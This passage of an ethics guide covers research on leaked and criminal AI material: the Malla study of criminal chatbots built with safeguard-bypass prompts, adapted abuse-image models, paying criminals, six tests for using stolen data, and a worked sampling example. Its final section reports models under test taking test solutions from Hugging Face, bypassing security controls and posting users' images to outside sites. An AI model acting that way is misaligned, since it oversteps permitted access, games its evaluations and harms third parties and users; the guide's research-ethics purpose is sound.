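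*Malla* (2024) examined the chatbots that criminals sell to each other for writing malware, phishing emails and scam web pages. The seller takes a commercial model or an open model without safeguards, puts a new interface on it and advertises it on an underground marketplace. The researchers studied 212 of these services and projects. They identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting around the safeguards of commercial models.

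Some buyers of a "criminal AI" were therefore using an ordinary company's model. This is useful to know because the company can close the seller's account, whereas nobody can withdraw an open model. But the study describes the market in 2023, when models were much weaker, so it is a better guide to how the trade works than to what criminals can now do.

Researchers can test a criminal chatbot with little added harm if they invent the targets, run any malicious code on isolated computers and never send a phishing email to a real person. They should give working prompts to the affected developers and publish only the general pattern, since a full list would help criminals until the developers had blocked the prompts.

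Image models that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images are different, because keeping one can wrong the victims. Offenders train some of these models on abuse images or on pictures of one child. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Anyone who holds such a model can make new images of those people, so keeping a copy is close to keeping the original images.

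The Act makes it an offence to possess one of these models, with a maximum sentence of five years, although the offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. A person has a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An academic might argue that a study of offenders' methods qualifies, but would be taking a serious risk. Researchers should leave these models to the police and authorised testers whether or not the offence is in force, because the harm to the victims is the same.

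### Harm to researchers

People who review violent or abusive material for work can develop lasting distress. The British government has promised that its testing experts will consider researchers' wellbeing as well as data security. The team that studied far-right platforms arranged limits on viewing time and access to counselling. These measures are useful, but it is better to reduce what anyone has to see. Software can sort the material first, and researchers can view the remaining pictures small, blurred and in black and white, or read a written description instead.

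The people most at risk are often those with the least power to refuse, such as students and paid labellers. Senior researchers should not give them the worst material just to avoid the tedium of sorting it themselves. Students and labellers should know what the work involves before they accept it, and be able to stop without losing pay or their place on the project.

Criminals may also retaliate against people who study them. Researchers who visit underground forums should not link their names or home addresses to the accounts they use. A team should agree in advance who will deal with threats.

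### Paying criminals

A researcher who buys stolen data goes beyond secondary use, because the payment rewards the theft and helps to fund the next one. A thief can sell the same file many times, so each buyer adds to the income, and the claim that someone else would have bought the data is a weak excuse. One American court protected a publisher that had allegedly paid for stolen documents, but this shows only that such a payment may be lawful. Paying a terrorist group or a gang under sanctions may itself be a crime.

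Buying from criminals for research is a harder case. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. They found that a few banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software they studied, which showed where banks and card companies could intervene. The purchases gave spammers some money but did not include anyone's private data.

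Buying a subscription to a criminal chatbot could be defensible on similar grounds if it revealed which company's model the seller was misusing. The researchers should first check whether the police or a security company already has access. If they still need to pay, they should get legal advice and an ethics board's approval, spend as little as possible, and state the amount in the paper. No similar argument would justify buying stolen conversations or abuse images, because the sale would harm the people in them again.

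## How can the value of a study be weighed against harm to the people in the data?

Researchers can reject most doubtful studies on simpler grounds, without weighing benefit against harm. For example, holding the file may be illegal, or volunteers may be able to supply the same evidence. The remaining studies need weighing, and a team can often make them much less harmful by opening fewer records.

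### Six tests, in order

A team should take these tests in order and stop at the first one it fails.

1. **Lawful possession.** May this team hold this material, in its own country, for this purpose? The test excludes child abuse images for almost everyone, and a good deal of stolen personal data.
2. **Necessity.** Could donated data, official prompts, an open-weight model or access granted by the company answer the question? The test excludes studies that use a leak because it is free and close to hand.
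3. **Added benefit.** Would anyone act differently because of the result? The test excludes studies that confirm what everyone already accepts, and studies of files too unreliable to support a conclusion.
4. **Added harm.** How much worse off could the study leave people than the theft already has? The test excludes studies that identify people or republish their words, and any other study whose likely harm exceeds its benefit.
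5. **Victims' expressed wishes.** Have the affected people asked for the material to be deleted? If they have, the test excludes nearly all use of private material. A company's objection to a study of its leaked prompt deserves a hearing but carries less weight.
6. **Ability to protect the material.** Can the team keep the file secure and make sure that someone deletes it? The test excludes many people working alone, however good their question.

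Legality and necessity come first because a team can usually judge them without opening the file. Teams that start with the benefits can easily persuade themselves that the study passes the other tests. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using ethical theories to justify a path they have already chosen, and want them to accept that "sometimes the answer is 'no'".

Only benefit and harm can be weighed against each other. A valuable result can outweigh a small risk to the people in the data, but it can't justify using stolen weights when an open-weight model would have worked. The tests overlap with Ienca and Vayena's six requirements, which don't separately cover requests for deletion.

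### When a court has forbidden access

Studying published hacked data can be unlawful, although Ienca and Vayena describe such studies as lawful on the face of it because the researchers had no part in the hack. In Britain, keeping stolen personal data can be an offence, and elsewhere a court order can make the study unlawful.

After a hacker broke into a database of millions of Qantas customers, the airline obtained an interim injunction in New South Wales to stop anyone, including third parties, from accessing or publishing the data, according to Reuters' *Australia's Qantas obtains court order to prevent third-party access to stolen data*. English courts make similar orders against unnamed defendants. The order in *University and College Union -v- Person(s) Unknown (injunction)* warns that anyone who knows of it and disobeys it may be held in contempt of court and fined or imprisoned.

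Court injunctions against using stolen data do little to stop thieves. In *Court Injunctions are the Thoughts and Prayers of Data Breach Response*, Hunt ridicules one that an Australian law firm won in 2023 against the ransomware gang that had hacked it. The order barred the gang from using the firm's data for anything except getting legal advice about the order. But a university has to obey an injunction, so researchers should check for one before downloading anything. If they have a strong case for access, they can ask the company or the court to make an exception.

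### Legitimate substitutes

A substitute for leaked data only has to be good enough for the decision that the study's result will inform, even if the leaked data would be better.

| Leaked material | Legitimate substitutes | What the substitutes may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An open-weight model of similar ability, or tests on the developer's machines | A hidden trait of one closed model, if the developer refuses access |
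| Source code | Open-source agents, or tests of the released product | How one product's safety checks fit together |
| System prompts | Official prompts, or permission to examine a product | Instructions that the company left out of the official version |
| Private conversations | Donated logs, datasets collected under notice, or invented conversations with the live product | How often a rare harm occurs among all of an app's users |

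A company can also let researchers count something without showing them any messages. The researchers write the counting program, the company runs it on its own machines, and the researchers receive only the totals. They have to trust the company to use its complete records, so an auditor or a regulator should supervise the process.

Working with a company makes researchers less independent. Abramova and Böhme chose not to partner with Ledger, partly because customers who had lost trust in the company might have answered a joint survey differently. Researchers who want access should still ask for it in writing and keep the reply, since a refusal is good evidence for an ethics board that they tried.

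### An invented example: the companion app

Suppose that a breach exposes 100,000 conversations from a companion app. A team wants to know how often the app's model encouraged users to harm themselves. The case is invented, and it is set up so that the study has a reasonable chance of passing the tests:

- The team may lawfully hold the file, and has a secure machine and an ethics board's approval.
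- The company denies that there is a problem and refuses access.
- An appeal for donated logs has failed. Tests of the live app show that the model can encourage self-harm, but not how often it does so with real users.
- The regulator will investigate only if the problem looks common.
- No user has asked for the data to be deleted.

The team expects a rate near 1% and wants to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This means that if it drew many samples in the same way, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. For a simple random sample from a very large collection, the number of conversations it needs is:

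n₀ = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence, p is the expected rate and e is the margin of error, both written as proportions. So:

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,508

The collection is not very large, and each conversation the team reads leaves fewer unknown. The finite population correction allows for this, with N as the total number of conversations:

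n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N) = 9,508 ÷ (1 + 9,507 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 8,683

The team can therefore leave more than 91,000 of the conversations, over 90% of the file, unopened. It has to choose the ones it does open at random, because searching for words such as "suicide" would lead it straight to the most sensitive conversations and would not produce a rate.

It should also ask whether it needs such a precise answer. A margin of 0.5 points would require only about 1,500 conversations, because halving the margin takes roughly four times as many. If the regulator would act on any rate above one in a thousand, a result between 0.5% and 1.5% is enough, and reading another 7,200 conversations would not change its decision.

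Labelling errors strengthen the case for the smaller sample. If readers wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless conversations, a true rate of 1% will look like 1.5%. This error is larger than the margin of error the team wanted, and reading more conversations will not correct it. The team would do better to spend its effort on clear definitions and a second reader.

Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, the team could start with 1,500 conversations and continue only if the estimate is too imprecise to use. Abramova and Böhme similarly calculated that 97 responses would estimate an average to within ten percentage points, sent their invitations in batches, and stopped after writing to 11.7% of the leaked addresses. The companion-app team should fix its stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the figure looks alarming would tend to overstate the problem.

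Sampling gives less protection to the people most at risk. If the model encouraged self-harm in 1% of conversations, the full sample would include about 87 of those conversations, and researchers would read them most closely. The result would apply only to this app and this period. It would give the share of conversations affected, not the share of users, since one person in a long crisis might account for many of them.

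On these facts, the study is defensible if the team starts with the smaller sample. It could lead to an investigation that protects many users, nobody has objected, and the team would never read the messages of most people in the file.

### How the verdict changes

If 300 of the app's users have donated their histories, the study fails the necessity test. The donated logs can't give a reliable rate for all users, but they can show that the model encouraged real people to harm themselves, in what circumstances, and whether it did so repeatedly with the same person. A regulator could reasonably demand the company's own figures on that evidence. The team should give the regulator the donated logs first and return to the breached data only if the regulator insists on a rate that nobody else can supply.

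If several hundred users instead ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, the team should delete the file and any sample it has drawn. The conflict is the same as in Scenario B, but the benefit is much less certain because the regulator might do nothing. The team could honour a handful of requests one at a time if those users supplied their account names, but several hundred requests suggest what other users would want if they knew about the study. The team may keep totals it has already calculated if nobody can be identified from them.

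The effect of an admission depends on what the company admits. If it accepts that the model often encouraged self-harm and has replaced it, an exact rate for the old model adds little, and the team should test the new one with invented conversations. But the company might say that this happened in only one conversation in 10,000, while critics believe that the rate was nearer one in 100. The difference matters, yet a much smaller sample could settle it. The chance of finding at least one case among n random conversations is:

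1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 459 conversations, the chance is 99% if the critics are right and less than 5% if the company is. The team could test the company's claim while leaving more than 99% of the file unopened.

### Safeguards and their limits

The team should copy as little as possible. It can draw its random sample, check it, and delete everything else the same day. The team still has to hold the whole file briefly, unless someone who already holds it lawfully can draw the sample. It also can't draw another sample after the deletion, so it should decide on the batches before it deletes anything.

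The sample should stay on an encrypted computer that has no network connection and that only named people can use. Pasting conversations into a commercial chatbot to label them discloses them to another company, but researchers can run an open-weight model on their own machine instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar choice after an intrusion in July 2026. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model on its own systems, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the records elsewhere for analysis. Isolating the sample does not stop a careless team member from repeating what they have read, and it does not affect copies held elsewhere.

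The team can avoid adding to the number of copies by not redistributing the sample. Quoting from it is risky even without names, because anyone else with the leaked file can search for the exact words and find the account that wrote them. Paraphrasing prevents this kind of search, but the details may still identify someone. An invented conversation is safer, as long as the paper says that it is invented.

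Researchers should tell the owner about an exposed file before starting a study, but the owner may not respond. Abramova and Böhme notified Ledger in October 2021 at the only email address on its website, but the company did not discuss the study with them until January 2022, after customers had reported the survey. Ledger later read the accepted paper and helped correct some facts.

A named person should be responsible for meeting the deletion date. Deletion should cover backups, notes containing extracts, and any model the team trained on the conversations, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. Nobody outside the team can easily confirm that it deleted everything, but an ethics board can ask for a signed record.

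In the provenance statement, the team should explain where the material came from, why substitutes were not enough, whether it told the owner, who reviewed the study, and when it deleted or will delete the data. The team should leave out the download address and the file's name because these details could help readers find the leak.

### Deletion and reproducibility

If the team deletes the conversations it sampled, a company that disputes the 1% figure can fairly complain that nobody can check it. But the longer the team keeps the conversations, the greater the chance that someone steals them.

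The best compromise is to check the labels before the deletion date. Researchers from another institution could visit, label the same sample without seeing the first team's labels, and report how often the two sets of labels agreed. If they often differ, the team can correct its definitions while it still has the text. Afterwards it can publish its code, labelling instructions and totals.

Researchers should be careful about publishing anything more detailed. A list of record numbers with labels may look anonymous, but anyone who has the leaked file could use it to find the people the model had encouraged to harm themselves. Publishing the labels in order along with the random seed (the starting number for the random selection) would have the same effect, because someone with the file could use the seed to repeat the draw.

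Deleting the conversations prevents researchers from later using them to study new questions or to find an error that both groups of readers missed. Repeating the study with donated logs, or with records that a regulator has obtained, would partly make up for this and would also show whether the finding holds for other users. For private conversations, that is a better use of effort than keeping the stolen text indefinitely. Leaked source code that contains nothing personal is different, because keeping a secure copy does little harm to the code's owner and lets others check a technical claim.

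If the company sues or a regulator opens an investigation, the team may have a legal duty to preserve the sample. The team should then stop using the data, seal it, and ask a lawyer whether the court or regulator can take custody of it.

### Whether to contact the victims

Customers of a companion app might first learn of the leak from the team's email, and a partner or parent who saw the email would learn that they used the app. The team would also have to keep the customers' addresses, which it otherwise has no reason to hold.

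The crypto-wallet survey is only a partial precedent. Nearly half of its respondents had already heard about the breach from Ledger and about 40% from online or social media, so few learned of it from the survey invitation. The survey also needed the people affected to take part, which counting a model's replies does not.

The company should normally send the notice, because it already has the addresses and usually has the legal duty. If it refuses, the team can tell the data protection regulator, or give the details to a breach-notification service such as Have I Been Pwned. The team should also publish its own notice before it starts, explaining the study and how to object. To act on an objection, the team needs a way to find that person's conversations. It could replace each account name with a code and keep the key on a separate machine until the deletion date.

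The team should agree with its ethics board beforehand on what to do if a conversation suggests that someone is in immediate danger, since the researcher who reads it will be distressed and may have little time. If the messages are recent, the quickest route is usually to alert the company, which can see whether the account is still active. If the company doesn't respond and the danger seems real, contacting the emergency services is more important than keeping the user anonymous.

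### Stolen material that a model collected

OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under test had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. A laboratory can therefore end up with stolen material that no person set out to obtain, and it still has to decide whom to tell and what to delete.

The laboratory should tell the owner first. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had accessed a limited set of its internal datasets. It was still checking whether partners' or customers' data was affected, and promised to contact anyone affected directly. The laboratory can help by listing what its models copied and where each copy went, which the owner's records may not show.

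Giving notice can become a large task. By late September, OpenAI was notifying dozens of third parties as its review continued, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI started with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website. The number notified later passed 100, with roughly 50 petabytes of data under review, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Starting with those cases makes sense for services that need repairs, but cases involving personal data should also come early, because the people affected may need to protect themselves.

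Deletion is harder, because the stolen files may be evidence. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion. They warned that failing to do so could bring sanctions if a lawsuit followed. California sued in November, as Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. A laboratory that deleted the files at once to protect their owner could therefore be accused of destroying evidence.

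A laboratory that is legally required to keep the stolen material can encrypt it, bar researchers from it and record every access. OpenAI did much the same with the unreleased model involved, deactivating and encrypting it and restricting researchers' access. When the legal duty ends, the laboratory should delete the files and confirm this to the owner. Until then, investigators may need to study the model's actions, which seldom requires reading the files it took. Outside evaluators can usually work from logs that hide the stolen contents.

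The laboratory also has to look for copies outside the sealed store. If records of the test run are later used for training, a new model could learn the stolen answers, and deleting the original files would not remove them from the model. Engineers should exclude those records from training and discard any test scores that the answers might have affected.

Some copies may be on other companies' servers. OpenAI found 53 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. It needed the sites' help to remove them, and by 25 September most were gone. Those users should hear about it too, because a stranger could have saved a copy of an image before it was removed.
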